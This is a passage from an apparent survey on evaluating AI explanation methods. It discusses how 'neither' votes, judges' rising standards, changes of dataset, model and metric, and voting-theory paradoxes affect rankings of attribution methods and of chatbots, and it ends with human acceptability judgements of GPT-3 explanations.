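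In the example, this is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 0% = 40%. When judges may answer "neither", the inputs in the second group no longer count toward the win rate. If A won equally often in both groups, its win rate would not change, so the ranking can reverse only if one method is better when explanations go well and worse when they go badly. For example, showing similar training examples could work very well when the data contain a close match and badly when they don't, while a heatmap might be mediocre on every input.

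Which order is more useful depends on what readers can do with a bad explanation. A loan officer who can ignore it and check the application by hand should prefer A, because A helps on 40 applications and B helps on none. But if the officer has to rely on the explanation shown, B's small advantage on the other 60 could matter more, for instance if A's failures are more misleading.

### Why "neither" is not a tie

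A judge who answers "neither" finds both explanations unacceptable but may still think one is worse, whereas a tie means that the two are about equally good, and both may be excellent. In the example, the judge rejects both explanations on 60 inputs and prefers B on all of them.

Some rating systems nevertheless count "neither" as a tie. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a website where two AI agents carry out the same computer task and people judge the results without knowing which agent produced which. A judge can choose one side, declare a tie, declare both unacceptable or abstain. The system stores "both unacceptable" under its own label, because it is a verdict on quality, but counts it as a tie when calculating ratings, which gives each agent half a win. Kovuru and Jannu justify this by arguing that the verdict expresses no preference between the two.

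Counting both ties and "neither" votes as half a win for each method hides the difference between success and failure. Suppose judges choose A on 20 inputs, choose B on 10 and declare a tie on 70. With another pair of methods, C and D, they choose C on 20, choose D on 10 and reject both on 70. Both contests end 55 to 45, so the Bradley–Terry model puts the same distance between A and B as between C and D. Yet judges rejected both C and D on most inputs, which a reader could learn from the separate labels but not from the ratings alone.

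Half a win each is also a guess about what judges would have answered if they had to choose. Here are three ways of dealing with the 60 rejections in the reversal example:

| What happens to the 60 rejections | Wins for A | Wins for B | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge has to choose anyway | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Each method gets half a win | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| The researcher discards them | 40 | 0 | 100% |

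None of the three win rates shows that the judge found nothing acceptable on 60 of the 100 inputs, so a researcher has to report that number separately.

Some evidence suggests that even ordinary ties do not mean equality. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Draws made up 30–40% of the votes. The researchers went through the votes in order, using the current ratings to predict each result and then updating them. When they stopped updating ratings after draws, their predictions improved by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though they still had to predict the draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help.

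Tang and colleagues suggest that draws reflect the question more than the models. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions, perhaps because both models answered correctly, but they were no more likely when the models had similar ratings. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found instead that draws are concentrated among closely matched models. Lee measured closeness by how evenly the decisive votes split between two models, while Tang and colleagues used the gap between their overall ratings.

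Tang and colleagues analysed all draws as a single category, which makes their results harder to interpret. In the earlier Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so almost half of the votes without a winner were rejections of both answers. If Tang and colleagues' draws were a similar mixture, they would include easy questions that both models answered well and hard ones that both answered badly. This might be why draws were more common on the easiest questions but showed no clear pattern at other levels of difficulty.

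### When consumers can refuse to choose

Marketing researchers have studied what happens when people can turn down every option. Their experiments involve products and small paid tasks, so the results can suggest, but not establish, how judges of explanations would behave.

The threshold model predicts that "neither" makes no difference if everyone's favourite is acceptable. But Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, found that a no-choice option can change what people choose even if they don't select that option. When they can decline, people consider which products are acceptable as well as which is best. They look at products one at a time instead of comparing them feature by feature. They also give more weight to features that are easy to judge without a comparison or close to their minimum needs. For example, someone who needs eight hours of battery life might give more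 weight to battery life when a laptop lasts eight and a half.

Judges of explanations might change their approach in a similar way. When they have to choose between two heatmaps, they might pick the one with sharper edges. When they can reject both, they might consider whether each one makes sense of the prediction. If so, researchers could not calculate the results of one study from the other, even if they knew every judge's threshold.

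A no-choice option can also take more votes from one product than from another. *Staying the Course* (Schrift and Parker, 2014) cites a 2003 study by Dhar and Simonson of which options lose the most in this way. If every product lost the same proportion of its votes, the order would not change, but unequal losses can reverse it. If A leads B by 55 to 45 and "neither" takes 20 votes from A but only 5 from B, B then leads by 40 to 35.

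Schrift and Parker showed that an unused no-choice option can affect what people do after choosing. They offered 106 online participants a word-search puzzle with a bonus for each word found. One group chose between two topics, capital cities and famous actors. A second group could also choose neither, though nobody did. A third group had famous ballet dancers as an extra topic, which nobody chose either. Participants who could choose neither worked on the puzzle for an average of 418 seconds, compared with 290 for those with two topics and 283 for those with three. Each topic's popularity was similar across the groups, so the experiment shows a change in persistence, not in preference.

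Schrift and Parker think that people who pick actors over cities learn from their choice only that they like actors more, while people who could also have refused learn that they consider the actors puzzle worth doing. In a second experiment, 189 people chose between two tasks, and again those who could choose neither persisted longer. Asking people whether they wanted to take part before they saw the tasks did not have this effect. This suggests that a study of explanations should offer "neither" next to the explanations themselves, since agreeing to take part doesn't measure the quality of explanations people see later.

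A "neither" option can be informative even if nobody uses it, because every winning explanation has then met some judge's threshold. But that threshold might be very low. Schrift and Parker deliberately made refusing unattractive by paying people to do the task. Participants in an explanation study might similarly avoid "neither" if they think the researchers want them to choose.

People may also answer "neither" for reasons unrelated to quality. Dhar (1997) proposed that people are more likely to put off a choice when the options are similarly attractive. A judge who can't decide between two excellent explanations might therefore answer "neither". Researchers can reduce this problem by also offering "equally good" and "can't decide" as answers.

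In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2020) had people choose between real goods. Some participants had to choose, while others could defer at a small cost. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. Forcing judges to state a preference may therefore add unreliable answers from those who would rather not have chosen.

### Asking two questions

When a judge answers "neither", the researcher doesn't learn which of the two explanations the judge prefers. A two-step design, which marketing researchers call dual response, avoids this problem. *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006) tested a version in which people first choose the best product from a set, then choose again from the same set with a no-choice option added.

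In the reversal example, the judge would pick B 60 times and A 40 times in answer to the first question. The researcher would learn from the second question that the judge accepted A all 40 times it won and rejected B all 60 times it won. The researcher could then report that B wins more often but only A is ever acceptable.

Brazell and colleagues also provide evidence that reversals may be uncommon. Standard models of consumer choice assume that adding an option does not change the relative popularity of the others. If twice as many people choose A as B, that ratio should hold after some of them switch to "neither". The reversal example breaks this rule, since the votes for A and B go from 40 and 60 to 40 and 0. But in their two studies of product choice, adding or removing the no-choice option produced little systematic violation of the rule. They also found that refusals depended more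 on how attractive the products were than on how difficult the decision was, which supports reading "neither" as a judgment of quality.

This is hard to reconcile with the changes Parker and Schrift found. The size of the effect may depend on how close the products are to people's minimum needs. The order of the questions could matter too, because people who have already picked a favourite may not examine each option separately. Researchers who study explanations could test this by giving some judges the two-step design and others a single question with "neither" as an answer.

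The two questions can also draw on different considerations. Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, asked people which product they preferred and then whether they would buy it. People took their budget into account only for the second question. The two-step design also produced more precise estimates, with a 30% gain in statistical efficiency over a single question. A doctor might likewise prefer the more detailed of two explanations but reject it because there is no time to read it during an appointment. In that case, even extensive data on the doctor's preferences would not predict which explanations they accept.

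If the second question is only about the favourite, it doesn't show whether the other explanation was also acceptable. Chen and colleagues recommend recording both a forced choice and whether the judge finds each explanation acceptable. This takes judges longer, but it gives an acceptance rate for every method as well as a ranking.

### Standards that rise over time

Acceptance rates from different times are comparable only if judges applied the same standard. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges' standards stayed the same on Chatbot Arena, where voters could choose either answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and learned the models' names only after voting. The researchers kept only votes on pairs of fixed model versions, so changes in the models could not explain changes in the verdicts. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

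For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, a large change given that the share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Ties stayed about as common, so the additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers.

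The order of the models hardly changed. Among voters who picked one of the answers in 2024, the share who picked the stronger model's answer changed by 0.00 points a month, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.26. Rejections of both answers rose by 1.91 points a month over the same period. The stronger model's share fell in the first months of the data, which start in May 2023, but those months had few votes and covered a small set of early models.

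A rising threshold could have changed the order, as it does in the reversal example when the threshold goes from 2.5 to 5. The order did not change during 2024, even though rejections rose by about 14 points, which suggests that such reversals did not dominate the chatbot comparisons. Some pairs could still have reversed, because Chen and colleagues averaged across many pairs and changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

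Harder questions do not seem to explain why voters became harsher. The rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English, and controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the questions barely reduced the main estimate. Companies can also change a model's settings without changing its version, so Chen and colleagues looked at models whose answers had stayed about the same length, and found a rise of 1.16 points a month. Changes to the website did not explain the trend either.

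Voters who were active for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the change did not come only from stricter people joining. Newcomers also started out stricter, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. The researchers tracked voters through identifiers based on their network addresses, which sometimes cover more than one person. Seeing a strong model did not make people harsher on their next vote, so any effect of better models on people's standards probably builds up slowly.

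Chen and colleagues think people came to expect more as chatbots improved. An average model from August 2024 has an expected score of about 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting ties and rejections as half a win. Yet 20.6% of all votes in August 2024 were "both are bad", up from 19.4% in May 2023. Someone who looked only at these rejection rates would conclude that chatbots had not improved.

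The votes cannot show exactly what changed in the voters. In the threshold model, *r* may have risen, or people may have learned to notice more flaws, which would lower *q* for the same answer. The available models also improved over those months, and their quality correlated almost perfectly with the date, so the data cannot separate the effect of model quality from that of anything else that increased over the same period.

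Researchers can correct for this drift by including unchanged items in every round of judging. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models that had received many votes. For each model, they used pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted this estimate from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, only three did, and one appeared to be getting better.

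The same correction could work for explanations, although this study cannot show whether people who judge explanations also become stricter. Suppose judges reject 20% of a method's explanations one year and 35% the next. If rejections of a fixed set of reference explanations rise from 25% to 38% over the same period, 13 of the 15 additional points probably come from stricter judging. The references should be saved explanations of the same predictions, because a fixed method can produce worse explanations when researchers apply it to harder inputs. Chen and colleagues similarly note that, for chatbots, saved pairs of questions and answers would be a more rigorous reference than the fixed models they used.

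The correction keeps the standard constant, but the original standard may have been too low. Chen and colleagues advise against removing all drift, because people's needs can really increase. They recommend reporting both the corrected and the current figures. A hospital choosing an explanation method needs to know whether its doctors would accept the explanations now, even if they would have accepted worse ones two years ago.

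## Whether rankings hold with new data, models and methods

A published ranking helps a hospital choose an explanation method only if the methods would rank in the same order on the hospital's own model and scans. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since participants in a study by Jeyakumar and colleagues preferred similar examples for photographs but LIME for tweets. The larger studies of this question score attribution methods with computed metrics, mostly of faithfulness, instead of human judges, which lets them test hundreds or thousands of combinations.

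### New datasets and models

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) compared eight attribution methods in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, using a platform they call Meta-Rank. They used 13 pairings of a network with a dataset, drawn from six convolutional networks (image models that look for patterns in small neighbouring regions) and four datasets of satellite images, food, objects and scenes.

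To score a method, they removed pixels from each image in the method's order of importance and tracked the network's accuracy. If a heatmap is faithful, removing the most important pixels first should quickly ruin the accuracy, and removing the least important first should barely affect it. Each removal order produces its own ranking, so the 13 pairings gave 26 rankings.

Duan and colleagues compared these with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* methods without ties, it is

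ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

where *dᵢ* is the number of places that method *i* moves. They called a correlation above 0.8 strong. This is not a very strict standard for eight methods. The winner can fall to fourth place, with the next three methods each moving up one, and the correlation is still 0.86. If the winner falls to fifth, it is 0.76. Few of the comparisons met the standard:

| What changed between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
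|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| The removal order | 9 | 0 |

The method Guided Backpropagation, for example, did very well on one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but came third from last on the same type of network trained on pictures of food. The rankings were stable only when the researchers compared different stages of one network's training, from the halfway point to the end.

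Part of the problem could be the test itself. Images with missing pixels are unlike any the network has seen, so its accuracy might fall for that reason and not because the missing pixels held important information. Duan and colleagues therefore repeated four of the cases with ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy estimates and was designed to make the two removal orders agree. None of the correlations between the four cases was strong.

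Duan and colleagues then combined all 26 rankings into one. For each pair of methods, they converted the share of test cases in which one beat the other into log-odds, then solved for a score per method so that the differences between scores match the log-odds. The scores resemble Bradley–Terry scores, with test cases in place of judges. Input×Gradient came first with 2.32, Integrated Gradients second with 2.07 and Deconvolution last with −3.97. The scores again average zero, so a negative score is not evidence that a method is bad, although Duan and colleagues describe the five methods with negative scores as performing negatively. The gap between the top two is small. It corresponds to Input×Gradient beating Integrated Gradients in about 56% of test cases, which gives little reason to expect it to win on a new network and dataset.

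In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They found that, within one kind of data, rankings usually carried over from one dataset or model architecture to another. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 metrics. It uses three datasets and three model architectures for each of three kinds of data: flat images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space.

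The two exceptions were CAM methods and LRP. CAM methods build a heatmap from the activity in a late layer, and their rankings varied more between architectures, perhaps because that layer represents different things in each. LRP traces an output back through the network layer by layer. It requires different rules for transformers than for convolutional networks, and its rank changed with the rules.

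Rankings differed much more between kinds of data. LIME's median rank for faithfulness was 16th of 17 on images but 6th of 14 on point clouds. LIME must divide an image into regions before testing them, and Klein and colleagues found that its performance depended heavily on how well the regions suited the image.

The two studies probably disagree in part because they compared different things. Duan and colleagues compared rankings from single test cases, each with one network, one dataset and one way of removing pixels. For each metric, Klein and colleagues took a method's median score on every combination of dataset and model, averaged these medians, and then ranked the methods. Pooling results this way removes much of the variation between settings. For example, if a method's rank typically varies by three places from one setting to the next, and the variations are independent, the average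 of nine such ranks varies by only one place. Pooled rankings can therefore look stable even when the order in a single setting, such as one hospital's, is hard to predict.

The choice of methods may also affect whether rankings hold. All eight methods in Meta-Rank trace the output back through the network, so some may perform similarly and easily swap ranks. LATEC also includes methods that alter the input and methods that use a transformer's attention, the weights with which it combines information from different parts of the input.

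A more recent study supports the less optimistic view. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven newer models of the vision transformer family, using the same 1,000 images. One of their tests checks whether the highest point of a heatmap falls inside a box drawn around the object. Rankings on this test had an average correlation of only 0.35 between models (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). The correlation was 0.17 between the convolutional network and the model least like it. Grad-CAM came first or joint first on five of the eight models and last on another.

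Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found the same dependence by ranking models instead of methods. They trained three networks to recognise lung diseases in chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped before and after the final stage of training. With heatmaps from LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable, with 0.69 against 0.64 for InceptionV3. The third network came last with both methods.

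### New metrics

Changing the metric can reorder methods even if the data and the model stay the same. Occlusion, for example, covers one patch of an image at a time and records how the output changes. In LATEC, it ranked 2nd of 17 methods on one faithfulness metric and 16th on another. For Occlusion and three other methods, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27% of the image tests. For methods such as Expected Gradients, they did so in a large majority of the tests.

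Metrics with the same stated goal can measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* calls this problem "rank non-equivalence".

One example criterion in that 2026 paper measures how closely an explanation's scores approximate changes in the model's output. This criterion and another can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one faithfulness metric often ranked lowest on another.

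Metrics do sometimes agree. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods with 17 metrics on eight datasets and four models that read documents such as forms and receipts. Five of the faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another. Two others correlated with none and were uninformative in this setting. One gave almost every explanation a score of 0, because the slightest noise made an explanation fail, and the other gave most methods nearly identical scores. Occlusion, on which the metrics in LATEC disagreed so much, had the best average rank for faithfulness.

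Saifullah and colleagues also tested whether the differences in rank were statistically significant, and many were not. On some metrics, most of the methods were indistinguishable even though their average ranks were far apart. A ranking orders methods even when they perform equally well, and chance can then change the order from one study to the next. This may explain some of the instability in other studies. If two methods perform equally well on every dataset, a change in their order does not show that the better method depends on the dataset.

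Rankings also depend on how results are averaged. Saifullah and colleagues ranked the methods in each setting and then averaged the ranks, whereas Klein and colleagues averaged scores before ranking. Suppose method A scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on three datasets, and method B scores 0.5 on each. A has the higher average score, 0.57 against 0.50, but B has the better average rank because it scores higher on two of the three datasets. Pooling can also change how well metrics seem to agree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found one pattern of agreement in the pooled results and a different one within a single dataset and model, which is the situation of a person choosing a method.

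Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, offers checks that could show how fragile a lead is, though the study covers ten leaderboards of AI models, not explanation methods. For each pair of leading models, Oh asked whether the gap in average score was more than trivial compared with the variation between datasets, whether the leader won on more than 60% of the datasets, and whether reversing the order would require removing more than a fifth of the datasets. The leader failed at least one check in more than half of the comparisons. Adding datasets did not necessarily lower the failure rate. On MMLU, which tests language models in 57 subjects, it was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57.

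### When a new method joins the ranking

Adding a third method to a ranking can also change the order of the first two. This does not happen if the ranking rule satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the order of any two methods depends only on how each metric or judge compares those two.

Average ranks do not satisfy this condition. Suppose three metrics rank method A above method B and two rank B above A. A's average rank is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. A researcher then adds method C. The first three metrics give the order A, B, C, and the other two give B, C, A. A's average rank is now 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B leads, even though every metric ranks A and B in the same order as before.

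| | Ranks on the first three metrics | Ranks on the other two | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although A and B are in the same order as before on every metric. On the last two metrics, C ranks between them and moves A down to third, but it never lowers B's rank because it does worse than B on all five. The developers of B could therefore take first place by entering a slightly worse version of B.

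Win rates have the same weakness. Before C arrives, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 40%. A beats C on three of the five metrics, so its rate stays at 60%, but B beats C on all five and its rate rises to 70%. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores does not prevent this reversal, because the method with more wins gets the higher score when every pair is compared equally often. The reversal could not happen if the results fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but these do not. Meta-Rank's scores can reverse in the same way, because each depends on a method's results against all the others.

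*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals in real results for language models. It ranks 15 models on world history questions by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped in the speed ranking. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

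### Arrow's theorem

A researcher could avoid the problem by comparing methods two at a time and ranking A above B whenever most metrics do. In the example, A beats B by three metrics to two, with or without C. But majorities can contradict each other. For three language models answering questions on formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues report these orders:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
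| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Shortness | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. No ranking of the three models can therefore agree with the majority of metrics on every pair.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this difficulty is general. He was writing about voters, but metrics can take their place. With at least three options and at least two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

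- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single voter always decides the result.

The theorem does not show that every benchmark fails, because its first condition covers combinations of rankings that may never occur. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns of rankings under which majority comparisons give a consistent ranking and meet the other conditions. The first two patterns also require an odd number of metrics.

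In the first pattern, the options can be arranged along a line, such as from small to large models, so that each metric has one best option and its scores get worse on either side of it. The example with A, B and C fits this pattern, with B in the middle, and the majority ranking is A, B, C. In the second, any set of options can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. In the third, any two metrics differ on the order of at most one pair of options.

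Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. The patterns guarantee consistent majorities, but majorities can also be consistent without them, so consistent rankings were more common than that. Majorities were consistent in 93.7% of individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With three measures of accuracy, the majorities never formed a cycle, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, they were consistent in only 80.8% of cases.

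Explanation methods would probably show a similar difference. Several faithfulness metrics agreed closely in the study of document models, so a majority vote among them may well give a consistent order. Combining faithfulness with other goals is riskier because the same method can rank high on one and low on another. On images in LATEC, Expected Gradients was among the best methods for faithfulness but came last on all three complexity metrics, which are supposed to measure whether an explanation is concise and understandable. LRP came first on all three but had a median rank of 14th for faithfulness.

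Klein and colleagues doubt that the complexity metrics measure what people find understandable. The metrics treat each pixel separately, so a few scattered pixels score better than one compact region, although a person might find the region easier to read. An overall ranking that includes such metrics could be perfectly consistent and still show little about interpretability.

When majorities form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one method still beats every other. If none does, researchers can report the smallest group whose members all beat every method outside it. A shortlist of three methods is less convenient than a single winner, but it leaves the conflict between the metrics visible.

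### Near-copies

New explanation methods are often variants of old ones, as Grad-CAM++ is of Grad-CAM, and similar options create a further problem for rankings based on people's choices. Brazell and colleagues used their no-choice option to check the rule that adding an option leaves the relative popularity of the others unchanged. The rule comes from an axiom the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives for choices that vary from one occasion to the next.

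In the standard counterexample, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in color, the axiom implies that it takes passengers equally from the car and the red bus, leaving each option with a third. In reality, almost all of its passengers would come from the red bus. A study that asked people to choose between a heatmap and a set of similar examples could run into the same problem if it added a second, almost identical heatmap. If 55 of 100 people prefer a heatmap, their votes might split 28 to 27, and the examples would win with 45.

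Showing only two explanations at a time prevents this splitting, but near-copies can still violate an assumption of the Bradley–Terry model. The model gives each option a single score, which implies that odds multiply. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. But when two options are nearly the same, people compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one may win more often than its overall popularity suggests.

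Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. To measure the effect in general, the researchers multiplied the difference between two scores by a factor *k*:

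log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *k* (*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)

The researchers set *k* to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a factor of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The 95% interval for versions ran from 1.20 to 1.76, and the estimate fell to 1.19 when the researchers counted each tie as half a win.

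Correcting for these factors barely changed the leaderboard. The corrected and original rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models had little influence on the overall order. They would have more influence in a study of explanation methods where half of the comparisons were between variants of the same method.

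These votes test only the rule that odds multiply, because Chatbot Arena never shows three answers at once. To test Luce's axiom itself, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose the best of three answers. Replacing an unrelated third answer with one from a near-copy of A's model raised the odds of choosing the other original answer over A by about 10%, as the bus example predicts. Much of this effect may come from differences between questions, since it was smaller and statistically uncertain when the researchers compared choices within each question. Because the judges were language models, the result is also only weak evidence about how human readers would choose among three explanations.

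### Stable rankings of bad methods

Even a ranking that passed every test in this section would not show that its methods work. The bank with the loan officers could repeat its study in twenty branches, with different models, metrics and types of loan, adding new methods each time, and find that A always beats B and B always beats C. The officers might still predict the model's decisions less accurately with A than with no explanation.

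Benchmark metrics can also rank methods consistently without showing that the best one is good. In the study by Nishankar and colleagues, one measure of faithfulness correlates the importance assigned to pixels with the effect of changing them. A perfect score is 1, but every method scored between −0.07 and 0.09 on every model. All the explanations may have been unfaithful, or the measure may have been too noisy to detect their faithfulness. In either case, a consistent ranking would not have made the best method a good one. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark compares methods with each other and does not test how faithful any of them is in general.

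## Judging explanations one at a time as acceptable or not

Researchers can test whether an explanation is good enough by showing it to people on its own and asking whether they accept it. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) collected these judgements and also asked people to compare explanations in pairs, so readers can compare the two kinds of judgement.

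The explanations came from GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models. Some were for multiple-choice questions that require common sense, such as what results from applying for a job. Others were for inference problems, where the task is to decide whether one sentence makes a second true, false or neither. For example, if a dog is carrying an object in the snow, then the sentence "the dog is asleep in its dog house" is false. GPT-3's explanation was "A dog cannot carry something while asleep".

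Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answer and asked only for an explanation, because they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. The study therefore measured how well GPT-3 could justify a correct answer, not whether it could report its own reasons for choosing an answer.

### The same explanations in pairs and alone

Judges compared GPT-3's explanations with ones that online workers had written for three earlier datasets. CoS-E and ECQA cover the commonsense questions, and e-SNLI covers the inference problems. For each of 250 problems per dataset, three judges saw the two explanations side by side and chose the one that better explained the answer.

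GPT-3 learned what an explanation should look like from 8 to 24 examples in its prompt. When the examples came from the datasets, it lost to ECQA by 52.7% to 34.4% and to e-SNLI by 63.6% to 24.8%. The researchers then wrote better examples themselves, and GPT-3 did much better:

| Rival | Preferred GPT-3 | Tie | Preferred the rival | Accepted GPT-3 alone | Accepted the rival alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
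| CoS-E | 78.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% | 75% | 5% |
| ECQA | 45.7% | 9.7% | 44.5% | 75% | 55% |
| e-SNLI | 40.7% | 9.7% | 49.6% | 50% | 85% |

The last two columns show roughly what share of individual verdicts on each explanation were "acceptable". I converted these shares from the averages that Wiegreffe and colleagues report on a scale from −1 (everyone rejects) to 1 (everyone accepts). Those averages are rounded to one decimal place, so the shares could be off by two or three percentage points.

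GPT-3's explanations won by their widest margin against explanations that almost nobody accepted. For the question about applying for a job, the CoS-E explanation was a garbled repetition of the question and answer. All three judges preferred GPT-3's, which was in better English but explained very little. It said that applying can result in being employed, "which is a positive outcome".

When judges compared explanations in pairs, they preferred GPT-3's and ECQA's about equally often, but when they saw explanations one at a time, they accepted GPT-3's about 20 percentage points more often than ECQA's. GPT-3 lost to e-SNLI by 9 points in the paired comparisons and by about 35 points in acceptance. Different groups of workers made some of these judgments, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, nobody could have worked out the acceptance rates from the paired comparisons.

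The comparison form also let judges answer "Both equally good" or "Both equally bad", but the published results combine these answers as ties. When GPT-3 imitated the CoS-E examples, 34.9% of the verdicts were ties. Many of these could have been "Both equally bad", since GPT-3 was copying faults from the dataset, including a phrase about rivers that flow "trough" valleys.

### What goes into a verdict

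Judges rated each explanation on seven qualities. They first saw it without the problem and decided whether it was grammatical and true, or whether they needed more information to tell. Then they saw the problem and its answer and judged how well the explanation supported the answer. The seventh quality was overall acceptability, and the table gives its Spearman correlation with each of the other six.

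| Quality | What the judges decided | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Whether the statement is grammatical | 0.31 |
| Generality | Whether they can judge its truth without more information | 0.25 |
| Support | Whether its new information is relevant to the answer | 0.22 |
| Factuality | Whether it is true | 0.17 |
| Amount | Whether it gives too little information, enough or too much | 0.16 |
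| New information | Whether it adds anything to the question and answer | 0.05 |

None of these correlations is strong, so no single quality determined whether judges accepted an explanation. But grammar mattered most and new information hardly at all, which is a problem for acceptance rates. An explanation that only repeats the answer cannot improve anyone's understanding, yet judges seem to have accepted such explanations almost as readily as others. GPT-3's explanations were nearly always grammatical but often added nothing new.

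### How many judges have to approve

Wiegreffe and colleagues counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three judges accepted it. Under this rule, 46.3% of GPT-3's commonsense explanations and 31.5% of its inference explanations passed. If two approvals are enough, the figures rise to 77.9% and 51.0%. Whether most of GPT-3's explanations count as acceptable therefore depends on how many judges must accept them.

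The researchers also had GPT-3 write four more explanations for each problem, for a total of 1,250 of each kind. The next table shows how many of these passed under each rule. Judges accepted the commonsense explanations in 55% of their individual verdicts. The last column shows how many would have passed if each verdict had independently had a 55% chance of approval.

| Approvals required | Commonsense | Inference | Commonsense, if verdicts were independent |
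|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 76% | 46% | 91% |
| At least two of three | 58% | 28% | 58% |
| All three | 32% | 14% | 17% |

The real pass rates vary less between rules than the independent ones, because judges partly agreed about which explanations were good. The usual measure of such agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

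The agreement measure α is 1 if judges always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For the 1,250 commonsense explanations, two judges of the same explanation disagreed 29.6% of the time. Verdicts assigned at random in the same proportions would disagree 49.4% of the time, so α is 1 − 29.6/49.4, or 0.40.

Across all seven qualities, agreement between judges was modest, at 0.48 for the commonsense problems and 0.31 for the inference problems. On the acceptability of GPT-3's original explanations, however, judges agreed more about the inference problems (0.52) than the commonsense ones (0.28). On the acceptability of ECQA's explanations, agreement was only 0.04. About 55% of those verdicts were approvals, but judges agreed little more than chance would predict on which explanations to approve.

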